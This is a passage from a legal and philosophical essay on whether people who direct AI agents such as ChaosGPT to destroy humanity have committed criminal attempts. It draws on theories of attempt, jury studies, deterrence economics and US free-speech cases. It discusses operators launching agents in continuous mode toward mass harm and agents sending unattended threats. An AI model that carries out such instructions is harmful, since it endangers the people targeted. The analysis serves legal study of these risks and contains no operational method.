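Suppose two people each plan a murder and shoot their intended victim. One victim dies, and the other survives because he is wearing a bulletproof vest the gunman didn't know about. Brink (2013), in *First Acts, Last Acts, and Abandonment*, uses this example to introduce *moral luck*, the problem of whether things outside a person's control can affect how much blame he deserves. Joel Feinberg argued in *Equal Punishment for Failed Attempts* (1995) that when would-be killers with identical intentions get different results, the difference must be due to something that one or the other did not control. If people deserve blame only for what they control, the two gunmen deserve equal blame.

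Most American states punish attempts less severely than completed crimes. According to Brink, the usual maximum for an attempt is half that for the completed crime. The Model Penal Code punishes most attempts as severely as completed crimes, but it makes an exception for murder.

The operator's failure was a matter of luck in the sense that he had no control over how good the models were in 2023, although GPT-3.5 would have failed every time. Someone who gives the same goal to a far more capable agent, with the same hopes, makes the same choice, so anyone who thinks luck should not affect blame has good reason to blame the two equally. The tool's weakness could count in the operator's favour if he had chosen it because he was reluctant to kill, but he chose it because he thought it might work.

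This reasoning can go too far. A few people who never heard of ChaosGPT might have run it in earnest if they had. Only luck kept them from doing so, yet nobody wants to punish them. Courts punish people for what they have done, and these people have done nothing. Whether to punish the operator then depends on how we describe what he did, since he typed a paragraph and pressed a key but may also have tried to kill everyone on Earth.

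### Yaffe on trying

Gideon Yaffe, a professor of law and philosophy at Yale, introduces the main idea of *Criminal Attempts* with a father who tells his daughter that she will get no ice cream if she jumps on the sofa. When he catches her charging towards it, she protests that he never told her not to *try*. She still deserves to lose the ice cream. Yaffe concludes that a ban on doing something is already a ban on trying to do it, which he calls the Transfer Principle. On this view, attempted murder is a crime for the same reasons that murder is, and the remaining question is what trying involves.

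His answer, the *Guiding Commitment View*, has two conditions. The person must have an intention that commits him to every element of the crime, and that intention must guide his conduct. It guides his conduct if he would have gone on to commit the crime, given the ability, the opportunity and no change of mind. Whether the crime was possible makes no difference.

The earnest operator meets both conditions, even if his agent can only produce text. He intends people to die, and he started the agent to cause their deaths. If the agent had been able to do what he asked and he had let it run, people would have died. The joker and the tester don't meet the first condition, because neither intends any deaths.

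Yaffe also offers a way to avoid deciding whether an AI agent is more like a gun or a hired killer. He discusses Ronald Decker, a Californian who paid an undercover detective $5,000 to murder his sister. Yaffe thinks Decker attempted murder if the law defines murder as *causing* a death, as the Model Penal Code does, but not if it defines murder as *killing*, because Decker meant somebody else to do that. Under a statute that defines murder as causing a death, an operator who instructs an agent to kill has attempted murder whichever comparison is better.

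Critics mostly object that Yaffe's account makes attempts start too early. Duff, in *Guiding Commitments and Criminal Liability for Attempts*, imagines a man who decides to rob a shop but worries that he is unfit. He believes an advertisement for a new strength-building breakfast cereal, and he opens his wardrobe to get shoes so he can go and buy some. His intention is firm and guides his conduct, so on Yaffe's view he is already trying to rob the shop. Duff thinks this is false, because “trying to rob a store” would be the wrong answer if somebody asked what the man was doing when he opened the wardrobe.

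The cereal-eater and the earnest operator are both serious about committing a crime, and both believe the advertising for a product that won't help them do it. The main difference is that the cereal-eater knows he still has to go to the shop and rob it himself, whereas the operator may think he has nothing left to do.

In his earlier book, *Attempts* (2010), Yaffe replied to this sort of objection by distinguishing between committing an attempt and being guilty of one in court. He argued that the law requires an act because acts are evidence of trying. A man might open a wardrobe for many reasons, so a court should acquit the would-be robber even though he attempted robbery. The same reasoning also supports acquitting the operator, because someone joking or testing the agent would have pressed the same key.

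But if the act matters only as evidence, other evidence might be enough. Brink mentions future brain scans, and borrows the philosopher Michael Bratman's example of a criminal who plans entirely in his head but blogs about it honestly. On Yaffe's theory, it is hard to explain why the blogger should go free. Such a case was unlikely in 2013, but people now tell chatbots what they are planning, and the chatbots' owners keep dated copies of the conversations.

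Yaffe's view also applies to an operator who repents. He discusses Arin Ahmed, a Palestinian woman who set out to commit a suicide bombing but changed her mind after seeing mothers with their children. He would give her a lighter sentence but not acquit her. He argues that one purpose of a sentence is to be just severe enough to have given the offender sufficient reason not to commit the crime, and Ahmed found such a reason without the threat of prison. Brink thinks that someone who gives up very early, for good reasons, does not deserve conviction. An operator who started an agent intending mass harm, then shut it down in horror ten minutes later, would be guilty on Yaffe's view but probably not on Brink's.

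### Duff on engaging with the world

Duff thinks a country that values privacy and freedom should punish only wrongs that involve “some active engagement with the shared social and material world”. The man at the wardrobe has bad intentions and perhaps a bad character, but he is not yet a robber. Duff compares him to a sculptor who is still getting his tools ready, because nobody could yet see the outline of a robbery in what he has done.

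In a 1996 book, also called *Criminal Attempts*, Duff described attempts as attacks on the interests that the law protects. On that account, a plan hopelessly out of touch with reality is not really an attack on anyone. He has since said that he is unhappy with much of the book, and he now accepts that people can be guilty of some impossible attempts. For example, he would convict a man who means to receive stolen goods but takes delivery of goods that are not stolen.

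Duff would probably treat the two earnest operators differently. The text-only agent's folder contains no chosen victim and no workable method, and nobody else has encountered any of it, so he would probably call the project preparation rather than an attempt. An agent that orders equipment and writes to strangers is already involving other people. If one of its emails asks somebody to poison a reservoir, the outline of a crime is fairly clear.

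The weakness of the view is that it gives courts no definite test. People can disagree about when a folder of text becomes part of a crime. If the text-only agent had written a working program for shutting down a hospital's computers, the program would clearly be part of one, even if it had never been sent anywhere. Duff admits that he cannot draw a sharp line, but replies that the ordinary idea of an attempt does not have one either. A precise rule would be little improvement if it counted opening a wardrobe as part of robbing a shop.

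Brink would give up the single line and treat attempts as more or less complete. He sees a plan as a series of steps ending in the criminal's last act. Blame should increase as the person nears that act, with important steps counting for more than trivial ones. This works well for the would-be robber, who has nearly everything left to do and deserves very little blame.

Judging an attempt by the operator's last act works badly for AI agents. In continuous mode, that act is starting the agent, so the attempt is complete before the agent has found a weapon or a victim. Counting the agent's steps as well would avoid this result, but the operator would then become more guilty, even while asleep, as the software worked through its list.

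### Fletcher on conduct that looks dangerous

*Objectivist vs. Subjectivist Views of Criminality* (Robinson and Darley, 1998) lists three patterns of liability from *Rethinking Criminal Law* (1978), by the American legal scholar George Fletcher: “subjective”, “harmful consequences” and “manifest”. Fletcher drew attention to the manifest pattern, an older way of thinking about crime in which conduct has to look criminal to an onlooker who knows nothing of the person's thoughts. Aiming a gun at somebody meets this test, but stirring sugar into coffee does not, even if the person stirring believes the sugar is arsenic.

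An onlooker watching the earnest operator would see a man using a laptop. If the onlooker could read the screen, he would see an instruction to destroy humanity, which is plainly criminal if meant literally, but most people would take it for a joke. The joker's and the tester's screens would look exactly the same, so a court that applied the test would have to either acquit the earnest operator or convict all three. It could do a little better with the agent that acts in the world, because some emails look criminal to anybody who reads them.

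Because the test requires visibly criminal conduct, it favours discreet criminals. A poisoner using real arsenic from an unlabelled jar looks as innocent as the man with the sugar but is far more dangerous. A defender of the test could reply that courts can punish hidden purposes only if someone searches for them. Requiring visibly criminal conduct first protects everyone else from that search. This protection matters more now that a search can turn up thousands of private messages to a chatbot.

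### Alexander and Ferzan on the off switch

Yaffe blames the failed killer for not treating other people's deaths as a good enough reason to stop. Duff points out that this is just as true of someone who knowingly takes a serious risk with other people's lives and happens to hurt nobody. If Yaffe's argument justifies punishing an operator who is trying to cause mass harm, it seems also to justify punishing one who gives the same instruction as a joke while believing there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. Duff tentatively answers by returning to the sculpture analogy. A half-carved block is an unfinished statue only if the sculptor means to carve one, and someone who merely takes a risk is not partway through causing harm because they do not intend it.

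Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, two American law professors, accept the conclusion that Duff wants to avoid. In *Crime and Culpability* (2009) they argue that all crimes are instances of one kind of wrong, which Duff summarises as conduct that “irrevocably unleashes an unjustified risk of harm”. On their view, intending harm is an especially bad reason for taking a risk. Until a person gives up control of the risk, he can still change his mind, so he does not yet deserve punishment. They measure the risk by what he believed, so someone who thought his gun was loaded cannot excuse himself by showing that it was empty.

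Operators can stop most AI agents. ChaosGPT's operator could have closed the program at any moment in the video, so he had arguably released nothing while he was watching it. He does release something once the agent takes an action he cannot undo, such as sending an email, or once he leaves it running unattended. A text-only agent does nothing irreversible, because the operator can delete its files. On Alexander and Ferzan's view, an operator who knows this is innocent, even if he hopes that people will die.

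The result is different if he doesn't know that the agent can still be stopped. Suppose he believes that it has already spread to other computers and that nobody can stop it. He thinks he has released a deadly risk, and by this standard he is as culpable as if he had. His culpability could therefore depend on whether he understood how to turn the agent off.

Their view can also reverse the usual ranking of the operators. A joker who foresees a small chance of disaster and leaves the agent running overnight for a video has, as he sees it, already released a risk, whereas an earnest operator with his finger over the switch has not.

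Many people will find this result too lenient. On this theory, a gunman whom police grab after he has taken aim does not yet deserve punishment, because he could still have lowered the gun. The same is true of an operator who spends months preparing but can still stop the agent until the final hour. Alexander and Ferzan's defenders can reply that stopping someone doesn't require punishing him, since police can take away a gun or a computer without sending anyone to prison.

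Another reply is that a switch does not guarantee control. An agent can send an email faster than its operator can read what it is planning. If he knows this and leaves the agent in continuous mode with a working email account, some of the risk is already beyond his control, even if he stays at his desk. He has much better control over an agent that waits for approval before every step, so the approval setting matters to his guilt here, as it does under limb (b) of the Model Penal Code.

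### The dummy, the talcum powder and the wax effigy

Fletcher thought people divided into “traditionalists”, who care whether harm occurs, and “modernists”, who care only about what a person controlled. Robinson, a law professor, and Darley, a psychologist, tested whether people divide this way. Their 48 participants were 27 students, aged 19 on average, and 21 jury-eligible residents of a New Jersey town, aged 51 on average.

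Each participant judged 14 short stories. In most of these, a man named John sets out to kill Paul, a prosecutor he blames for ruining his father's life. Participants could decide that John was not liable, that he was liable but should not be punished, or that he deserved one of eleven penalties ranging from a day in prison to death. On the punishment scale, 5 stands for one year in prison, 6 for three, 7 for seven, 8 for fifteen, 9 for thirty and 10 for life.

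| What John does | Average score | Roughly equivalent sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Shoots Paul dead | 10.10 | Life |
| Shoots at Paul and misses | 8.38 | 15 to 30 years |
| Shoots a lifelike dummy, thinking it is Paul | 7.94 | Just under 15 years |
| Aims at Paul, but a guard grabs the gun | 7.33 | 7 to 15 years |
| Plans the murder with an undercover officer | 6.29 | Just over 3 years |
| Plans the murder with a real accomplice | 6.06 | About 3 years |
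| Gets a gun to kill Paul and goes no further | 5.73 | 1 to 3 years |
| Smuggles cocaine | 7.40 | 7 to 15 years |
| Smuggles talcum powder, thinking it is cocaine | 5.06 | About 1 year |

Nearly all participants wanted to punish the man who shot the dummy, and almost as severely as the man who missed. The small difference between the two scores may have been due to chance. Participants disagreed more about the smuggler with the talcum powder. Six of the 48 thought he was not liable at all, and five more would not have punished him. Only one participant consistently treated a failed murder as just as bad as a successful one.

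Most participants used a belief-based rule to decide whether John was guilty, and then reduced his sentence if nobody was hurt or if he was still far from completing the crime. They were therefore neither traditionalists nor modernists. English judges take a similar approach when they sentence people for preparing terrorism.

The story in which John shoots a dummy is a poor guide to how people would judge AI operators, because his gun worked and only his target was wrong. Robinson and Darley acknowledge that people would react very differently to a man who made a wax dummy of his enemy and shot it, believing this would kill the enemy. The story in which John gets a gun and goes no further is closer to the text-only case in how little he has done, but he still has a weapon that could kill.

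In *Lay Perspectives on Legal Conundrums* (1995), Finkel, Maloney and colleagues tested how people judge attempts that use hopeless methods. They recruited 97 college students, and in the first experiment each participant read one of five stories about an impossible crime. In one, a man shoots a tree stump, believing it is the person he wants to murder. The students often preferred to convict, but for some kinds of mistake this preference weakened or reversed. According to Robinson and Darley, guilty verdicts were common when any reasonable person would have expected the act to kill and infrequent when no reasonable person would, most clearly in the case of a man who stuck pins in a wax effigy.

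This is close to Minnesota's rule on obvious mistakes, and it suggests that a jury's view of the earnest operator would depend on how foolish his faith in GPT-3.5 seemed. The evidence is thin, with an average of at most about twenty students per story. The students were also less willing to convict when they thought the potential harm was high but the actual harm was not. If that finding is reliable, the scale of a goal like destroying humanity might help a prosecutor less than one would expect.

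Other studies have looked at when an attempt begins. Darley, Sanderson and LaMantia (1996), in *Community standards for defining attempt*, found inconsistencies between ordinary people's standards and the Model Penal Code. Sood (2019), in *Attempted Justice*, studied how people apply the legal tests and found that they read “substantial step” narrowly, which should worry a prosecutor whose main evidence is a prompt. She wants legislatures to rethink how they write the tests and courts to rethink how they explain them to jurors.

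These experiments used guns, powders and wax, but most people are unsure what an AI agent can do. A participant who convicts the operator may think that intent is enough, or may believe that GPT-3.5 was dangerous. To tell which, researchers would have to ask participants how likely they thought the agent was to succeed. They could also show different groups the same operator with different tools, such as a folder in one version and an email account in another.

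### Using public opinion to write the law

One of several reasons Robinson and Darley give for criminal law to follow shared intuitions is that people mostly guess what the law is from their own sense of right and wrong, a finding they take from Darley and colleagues. A law that departs from those guesses gives people poor warning. By this standard, convicting an operator who earnestly tried to kill people would be fair enough, because he could hardly claim he thought it was allowed, whereas an operator who was joking could claim this with some justification.

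They also argue that people are more willing to obey a legal system they think is just. This gives legislators a practical reason to avoid outcomes that most people would find absurd, such as a life sentence for the man with the effigy. But their experiment measured which sentences people chose, not whether matching those sentences would make anyone more law-abiding.

Agreement among participants cannot settle the moral argument between Yaffe and his critics, because most people could be wrong. Such studies also partly measure prejudice, as Sood found when people judged Muslim defendants more harshly. A legislature that wrote public intuitions into law would include that prejudice unless it first worked out which intuitions it could defend.

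Nor can anyone take a prison term for AI operators directly from the table. Robinson and Darley designed their study to find patterns in how people compare cases. Forty-eight participants may be enough for that, but a sample that small is weak evidence of what the whole country thinks. Every participant saw all the stories, which may have made small differences between the stories seem more important. The researchers tried to limit this by telling participants they could treat two stories alike. The averages are also less exact than they look, because a step from 5 to 6 on the scale adds two years and a step from 8 to 9 adds fifteen.

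## Economic models and crime studies on deterrence

A legislature may care less about what a failed operator deserves than about whether punishing him would deter someone more dangerous. Economists who study crime usually assume that people weigh what they hope to gain from a crime against what they expect to lose, as Fisher (2014) explains in *Economic Analysis of Criminal Law*. On that view, it is odd to punish failure. Posner (1985) asked in *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law* why the law should punish conduct that imposed no costs if the purpose of punishment is to make criminals bear the full cost of their acts.

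### The price of failing

Posner considers a bank robber who cannot be sure of getting the money. If the law ignores failed robberies, he loses nothing by failing. If the law punishes them, he risks going to prison without getting any money, which makes robbery less attractive even though the sentence for a successful one is the same.

*Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts* (Shavell, 1990) built a model on a similar idea. Shavell assumed that people commit a harmful act only if their gain exceeds the expected sanction, which is the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. He counted any potentially harmful act as an attempt, which is broader than the legal definition. In one version of the model, courts know how likely the act was to cause harm and how bad the harm would have been, while in another they have to estimate.

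Shavell concluded that punishing attempts is worthwhile because it raises the chance of punishment at little cost. He later explained in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (2003) that police come across failed attempts while they are already chasing and investigating people who have done harm. The saving is smaller for AI operators, because an officer on patrol may hear a shot that misses but not a man typing a prompt at home.

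Punishing failure can greatly increase the expected sentence when success is rare, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing what its operator wants. The operator has a 50% chance of punishment if it succeeds and a 20% chance if it fails, and the sentence is thirty years either way. If the law punishes only success, his expected sentence is 0.001 × 0.5 × 30, or 0.015 years, which is between five and six days. If the law also punishes failure, his expected sentence rises by 0.999 × 0.2 × 30, to about six years.

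If a legislature punished only success, the expected sentence would be only eleven days even if the police caught every successful operator. To raise the expected sentence to six years by lengthening prison terms, the legislature would have to set a term of about 12,000 years. Long sentences also deter less than their length suggests, because people care less about the distant future. Posner calculated that, for someone who discounts the future by ten percent a year, a twenty-year sentence is only about 1.4 times as bad as a ten-year one.

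If success means the end of humanity, nobody would be left to arrest the operator, so a law that punishes only success cannot deter him. A law that also punishes failure still gives him an expected sentence of about six years, because nearly all of it came from the risk of failing.

*Punishing Attempts*, a section of an American textbook, describes an old objection to this reasoning. People who set out to commit a crime expect to succeed, so a penalty for failing adds nothing. The textbook credits the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart with an answer, and not every criminal is so confident. But when success means extinction, the threat of punishment weakens as the operator's faith in his agent grows, because people respond to the odds as they see them. If he thinks the agent has an even chance of killing everyone, his expected sentence falls from six years to three. If he thinks the chance is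 90%, it falls to about seven months.

### Acts that could never cause harm

An incapable agent has no chance of success. Posner compares a man who shoots a pillow, thinking it is a sleeping person, with a man who stabs a voodoo doll. He sees little point in imprisoning the second man, because prison is expensive and would prevent no crime in his case. Shavell reaches the same result by considering the type of act. The law should deter shooting at things that look like people, even when the target is a dummy, because such shooting usually hurts somebody. It has no such reason to deter stabbing dolls, which hurts nobody.

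On this reasoning, deterring people whose agents cannot work prevents no harm. It may even cause some, because a person relying on GPT-3.5 and a folder of text to commit mass murder might switch to a more dangerous method if deterred.

Shavell's test, like Austria's rule on impossible attempts, depends on how one describes the act. For deterrence, the useful description is one the operator could have applied himself, because the threat of punishment can influence him only through what he knows. The relevant odds are therefore his own estimate, which the economist David Friedman calls “subjective probability” in the title of *Impossibility, Subjective Probability, and Punishment for Attempts* (1991).

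Suppose that 1% of the agents in use could do serious harm, that operators cannot tell which ones, and that courts convict only the operators of those agents. With the same 20% chance of punishment and thirty-year sentence, each operator's expected prison time falls from six years to about three weeks. Excusing the operators of harmless agents would therefore remove nearly all of the deterrent for operators whose agents are dangerous.

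If operators can tell harmless agents from dangerous ones, excusing those who use harmless agents does not weaken deterrence, because an operator who knows that his agent is dangerous still expects a sentence of six years.

The value of punishing operators of incapable agents therefore changes as agents improve. In April 2023, excusing them would have been safe, because no publicly available agent could carry out a massacre. The case for punishing them becomes much stronger once a few dangerous agents are available and look like all the others. If half of all agents were dangerous, excusing operators of the other half would still halve the expected sentence, to three years. Once nearly every agent is dangerous, there are few operators left to excuse.

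Operators can tell some incapable agents from capable ones. Anyone who runs GPT-3.5 today knows, or could easily find out, that it is old. But someone who pays for a leading model may not know how much its safeguards will limit it.

### Trying again, or waiting

In a footnote, Shavell makes an exception for the man with the doll if he would have gone on to shoot his enemy. Such a man was “trying to kill an enemy by some means”, and there is a reason to punish him. The Japanese sulphur poisoners fit this exception, and so does an operator who would run the same prompt on every new model.

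A cleverer operator would wait for a capable model. Utset (2013), in *Inchoate Crimes Revisited*, points out that nobody can undo a crime and that most offenders can choose when to commit one, so a rational offender often gains by waiting. AI adds to that gain because the tool improves in the meantime. A law that punishes early failures gives a patient operator one more reason to wait until his agent is good enough. The public would be safer if he tried early with a weak model such as GPT-3.5, because he would fail and might attract attention.

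Few offenders are likely to be that patient. Utset argues that many of them want immediate rewards, overlook complicated risks and misjudge how they will feel later. He thinks laws against attempts and conspiracies work better on such people than the standard economic model predicts, because the penalty applies during the planning stage, before they have gained anything from the crime. Some will keep putting off the precautions they need and never begin, or the police will catch them first.

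An AI agent removes much of that stage. Typing five goals into a program takes less time and effort than buying a gun and finding the victim, and a furious person can do it before calming down.

### Certainty and severity

Research on real offenders supports raising the chance of punishment much more than lengthening the sentence. In *Deterrence*, a review for economists, Nagin (2013) found that studies of changes in police presence consistently showed a deterrent effect, while making already long sentences longer had at most a modest one. Durlauf and Nagin found very substantial evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime, but little evidence that its severity adds much. Nagin offers one explanation in a 2017 chapter, also called *Deterrence*. Getting caught has informal consequences, such as other people's disapproval, and a person may suffer these even if the sentence is short.

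The speed of punishment may also matter. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks it second, after likelihood and before severity. Nagin is more doubtful in his chapter, because a person who is going to prison anyway may reasonably prefer to serve the sentence sooner.

In the invented example, a legislature should worry more about the 20% chance of punishment than about the thirty-year sentence. For the earnest operator with a text-only agent, 20% is almost certainly too high. If his agent saves its plans on his own computer, the police may never hear of him, and even if they did, a court in most of the countries compared earlier would probably acquit him of attempted murder. With a 1% chance of punishment, his expected sentence is less than four months. Doubling the sentence to sixty years would add less than four more months, and he would not live to serve most of the extra thirty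 years.

The studies of police presence are also an imperfect guide to deterring AI operators. An operator cannot see the employees who review conversations at an AI company the way a burglar can see a patrol car, so hiring more reviewers would deter the operator only if he heard about it. Tyler notes that people's estimates of risk often, but not always, affect whether they break rules.

JanPro wanted ChaosGPT's author prosecuted partly because joking about murderous AI might become a habit. The evidence gives this argument some support. A joker gains only a few laughs, so even a small but visible risk of punishment would probably stop him. But the threat would be most likely to deter the least dangerous person, and it might also stop the tester, whose work is useful. Shavell calls this a chilling effect on desirable acts. In his model, punishing only people at fault avoids this effect as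 long as courts never misjudge fault.

### Attackers who expect to die

The threat of prison can deter only people who expect to be alive to serve the sentence. Guy Bartkus died in his own bombing in Palm Springs, and anyone who sincerely expects an AI agent to end humanity expects to die too. Shavell observes that people who intend harm are generally harder to deter than careless people, because they want the result. Researchers know much less about deterring suicidal or ideologically driven attackers than about deterring ordinary criminals. Court records cannot supply this knowledge, because they omit people who were tempted to attack but decided against it.

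Someone willing to die in an attack may still fear failing, because an attacker who survives could spend decades in prison, which he may dread more than death. Punishing only successful attacks would not use that fear to deter him. However, this is speculation, and a government should not rely on it.

Helpers are probably easier to deter. Eric Feight, who built the remote control for Crawford's x-ray weapon, did not have to be willing to die for the plan, and a person like that has a job and a family to think about. But an AI agent can do some of the work that once required helpers, and the threat of prison does not deter it. The operator with the text-only agent needs no helpers until he tries to carry out one of its plans.

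### Early arrest and imprisonment

Some lawyers think deterrence is not the main reason for punishing attempts. Ira Robbins, whose 1989 article CALI quotes, argued that a person willing to risk the penalty for the full crime is unlikely to worry about the penalty for attempting it. He thought the main function of attempt law was to let police step in before the harm. Utset similarly argues that a shooting may take seconds but the preparation takes much longer, so police have a better chance of preventing it if they can make an arrest during the preparation.

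Police may also have time to shut down an AI agent after the operator has finished, because it could keep working for days. When they learn of it, they will rarely know whether it is capable of mass harm. That uncertainty is a good reason to let them seize the computer and question the operator, but a weaker reason to convict him once an expert has shown that the agent was harmless.

Imprisonment also prevents crime by keeping an offender away from potential victims, which criminologists call *incapacitation*. According to Shavell, this can justify imprisoning even someone who can't be deterred, if he is dangerous enough. Posner adds that the benefit depends on whether anybody takes the prisoner's place. When a drug dealer goes to prison, another dealer may take over his customers, but a violent criminal is less likely to be replaced. A man who plans to kill everyone has no one waiting to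 replace him, so imprisoning him would prevent whatever he was going to do next.

An operator with a folder of text might not have done anything further. Posner thinks a man who merely tells a friend he intends to rob a bank is much less likely to rob it than a man whom a guard seizes inside. Imprisoning the first man therefore brings less benefit and a greater risk of a mistake. The operator has done a little more than talk, but he is much closer to the first man than to the second.

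Prison may not make an operator less dangerous after his release. According to the Office of Justice Programs' summary, a review by Nagin, Cullen and Jonson (2009) found that imprisonment had no effect on later offending or slightly increased it, compared with sentences served outside prison. The reviewers warned that the evidence was too weak to guide policy. Most offenders become less likely to commit crimes as they get older, but an operator's tools improve while he is in prison. If a court had sentenced ChaosGPT's operator to three years in April 2023, he would have come out in 2026, when agents were far more capable than GPT-3.5. For an operator who really wanted people dead, supervision after release, which Italian courts can order, might protect the public better than a few more years in prison.

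### Reasons to switch the agent off

Deterrence also affects how severely the law should punish an attempt. Posner argues that if attempted murder carried the same sentence as murder, someone who had fired and missed might as well fire again. Shavell replies that the law could keep the two sentences equal and still discourage a second shot by punishing repeated attempts more heavily or by being lenient to people who give up.

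Leniency for operators who give up is particularly useful with AI agents, because an operator who has started one in continuous mode may have hours or days in which he can still close the program. The law should give him a reason to do so. The Model Penal Code does, by offering a defence to people who give up voluntarily, while an operator convicted in England could hope only for a lighter sentence. Shavell's proposal works only if courts can distinguish someone who gave up from someone who was interrupted. An agent's log could help, since it may record when the program stopped and whether the operator closed it himself.

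### Private models and publicity

Punishment can also change how people commit a crime. Katyal begins *Deterrence's Difficulty* with the economics of substitution, people's tendency to switch to an alternative when the price of something rises. An operator who reads that a company's records led to a conviction may switch to a model that runs on his own computer. In the invented example, that might reduce his chance of punishment from 20% to 1%. Operators with something to hide are the most likely to switch, so companies might end up monitoring mostly jokers. If the private model is weaker, the switch makes him less dangerous for now, but this benefit will shrink as private models improve.

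Publicity is harder to avoid, because a punishment deters only people who hear about it, and they hear about the crime too. ChaosGPT's Twitter account gained thousands of followers without a criminal trial, and a trial would probably have attracted many more. Most imitators would be joking, but one of them might be serious and have a better agent. Prosecutors could keep the exact prompt out of their press releases, but this would not help much, because anyone can think of asking an AI agent to destroy humanity.

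## Free-speech rulings on jokes, fiction, research and threats

In his video, ChaosGPT's operator does little except type. An American defence lawyer would call the typing speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects even when it is hateful, and a prosecutor would call it operating a machine. A federal appeals court faced the same ambiguity with computer code in 2001, when it ruled against Eric Corley, a magazine publisher who had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech, since programmers can read it and learn from it, but held that the government could restrict it because of what it made a computer do. By that reasoning, posting ChaosGPT's five goals on a forum is mainly speech, but typing them into a running agent is mainly using a tool.

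### Incitement without a listener

The leading American ruling on speech that encourages violence is *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had told a filmed rally that there "might have to be some revengeance taken" if the government went on suppressing white people. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction, holding that a state can punish people for advocating crime only if they mean to produce imminent lawless action and their words are likely to produce it. Teaching American History's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* explains that his conditional wording fell short of an immediate call for violence. Sykes's *In Defense of Brandenburg* notes that few other countries protect such speech as strongly.

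The *Brandenburg* test makes sense only where a speaker is trying to persuade people. A crowd can think about what it hears, argue, and go home, so the speaker can be punished only when there is no time left for that. ChaosGPT's operator was setting Auto-GPT's goal, not trying to persuade it. *Brandenburg* would protect him if he wrote an essay urging readers to destroy humanity, but it probably has little bearing on the instruction he gave the program. If courts did apply the test to prompts, it would protect every operator of an incapable agent, however murderous his intent, because a model like GPT-3.5 was never likely to kill anyone, imminently or otherwise.

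It may not protect detailed plans either. In 2002 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of a man accused of advising gang members on how to organise themselves. In a comment quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Incitement to Imminent Lawless Action*, Justice Stevens said that long-range criminal planning can include "the preparation of written materials", and he warned against treating such speech as mere advocacy. His comment is not binding, but the materials he described are much like those in the folder that the earnest operator's text-only agent fills.

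### Speech that is part of a crime

Prosecutors would probably rely on an older Supreme Court ruling, *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), which held that the First Amendment does not protect speech that is an integral part of a crime. In that case, a union had picketed an ice company to make it join an illegal restraint of trade. The same principle allows people to be imprisoned for ordering a murder, even though they do it with words. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, connects the principle to the later rulings on soliciting crimes.

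The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Williams* (2008) extended the principle to offers that nobody could fulfil. The case concerned a federal ban on offering or requesting child pornography. A lower court had objected that the ban could catch a “braggart, exaggerator, or outright liar” who had no such material. The Supreme Court found this objection strange, reasoning that the government may ban both fraudulent offers and offers of illegal goods, so it may also ban offers that are both. The majority added that a mistake about the facts does not protect the speaker, just as it would not protect someone charged with attempt. Someone who requests the images from an undercover officer is guilty even if the officer has none.

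The earnest operator therefore cannot raise a constitutional version of the impossibility argument by claiming that his instruction became protected speech because the agent was too weak to follow it.

A braggart can be convicted under that statute only if he wanted somebody to believe him. The joker also announces something terrible that he does not mean, but he expects his viewers to see that the agent will fail. The ruling also preserved the difference between proposing a crime and advocating crime in general. Telling people “I encourage you to obtain child pornography” would not break the law, but recommending a particular item in order to start a transfer would. “Destroy humanity” is closer to the general remark because it includes no victim, method or date.

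*United States v. Hansen* (2023) also depended on how specific the crime was. Helaman Hansen had sold immigrants a phony adult-adoption scheme that he said would make them citizens. He argued that the statute, which bans encouraging or inducing illegal immigration, covered a great deal of innocent speech. The Supreme Court upheld the statute 7–2 by reading it narrowly. According to SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Hansen*, the ban now covers only “the purposeful solicitation and facilitation of specific acts” that the speaker knows to be illegal. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Hansen (2023)* describes the dissenters' fear that such a law would still silence people. The dissenters had a point, because most people who look up a statute never read the ruling that narrows it. A court might likewise uphold a badly worded ban on directing AI toward harm by reading it narrowly,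 but the ban could still frighten off testers.

These rulings settle only what a legislature is allowed to punish. A prosecutor still needs an offence that fits, and solicitation does not, because a lone operator has solicited nobody. If a court also finds that he did not attempt or prepare for a crime, his words are not part of one, and the *Giboney* rule does not apply to them.

### Threats that only a machine reads

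Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages over two years to Coles Whalen, a musician who never answered and kept blocking him. One message told her to die. A Colorado jury convicted him of stalking, but in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) the Supreme Court set the judgment aside. It held that the state must prove a defendant had some understanding that his words were threatening. Recklessness is enough, meaning that the defendant consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as a threat of violence. FIRE, a free-speech group, wanted the Court to require knowledge or purpose.

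Recklessness matters only if there is a threat, and whether there is one depends on what the words convey to the person who receives them. Nobody receives a private prompt unless the AI company's reviewers count, and they probably should not. A reviewer who comes across a murderous prompt learns that someone may be in danger, as a cleaner would from finding a murderous diary, but the diary is not a threat to the cleaner. A message meant only for a machine is therefore better treated as evidence of danger than as a threat.

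ChaosGPT's tweets did have readers, and the best precedent for defending them as a joke is *Watts v. United States* (1969). Watts, a young man facing the draft, said that if the army gave him a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The Supreme Court called this “political hyperbole” and reversed his conviction, according to Law & Crime. ChaosGPT's tweets are even less likely to frighten a particular person, because they complained about the whole human race in the style of a cartoon villain.

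The joker runs a more realistic risk if he gives the agent an email account and leaves it running unattended. Suppose the agent, which he has described as destructive and manipulative, emails a named journalist and threatens to kill her. Although he did not write the message and may never have seen it, he had accepted the warning about continuous mode, and a court might well find that reckless. He would almost certainly be safe if the Supreme Court had required purpose rather than recklessness, a standard FIRE would have accepted.

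### The police officer and the cannibalism website

Gilberto Valle was a New York City police officer who lived with his wife, Kathleen Mangan, and their baby daughter. At night he talked to strangers on a website called Dark Fetish Network about kidnapping, torturing, killing and eating women he knew. He sent the strangers photographs of these women, including his wife. In September 2012, Mangan found pictures of dead women on the laptop she shared with Valle. She installed software to record his activity and found a discussion about butchering her. She moved out with their daughter and contacted federal authorities.

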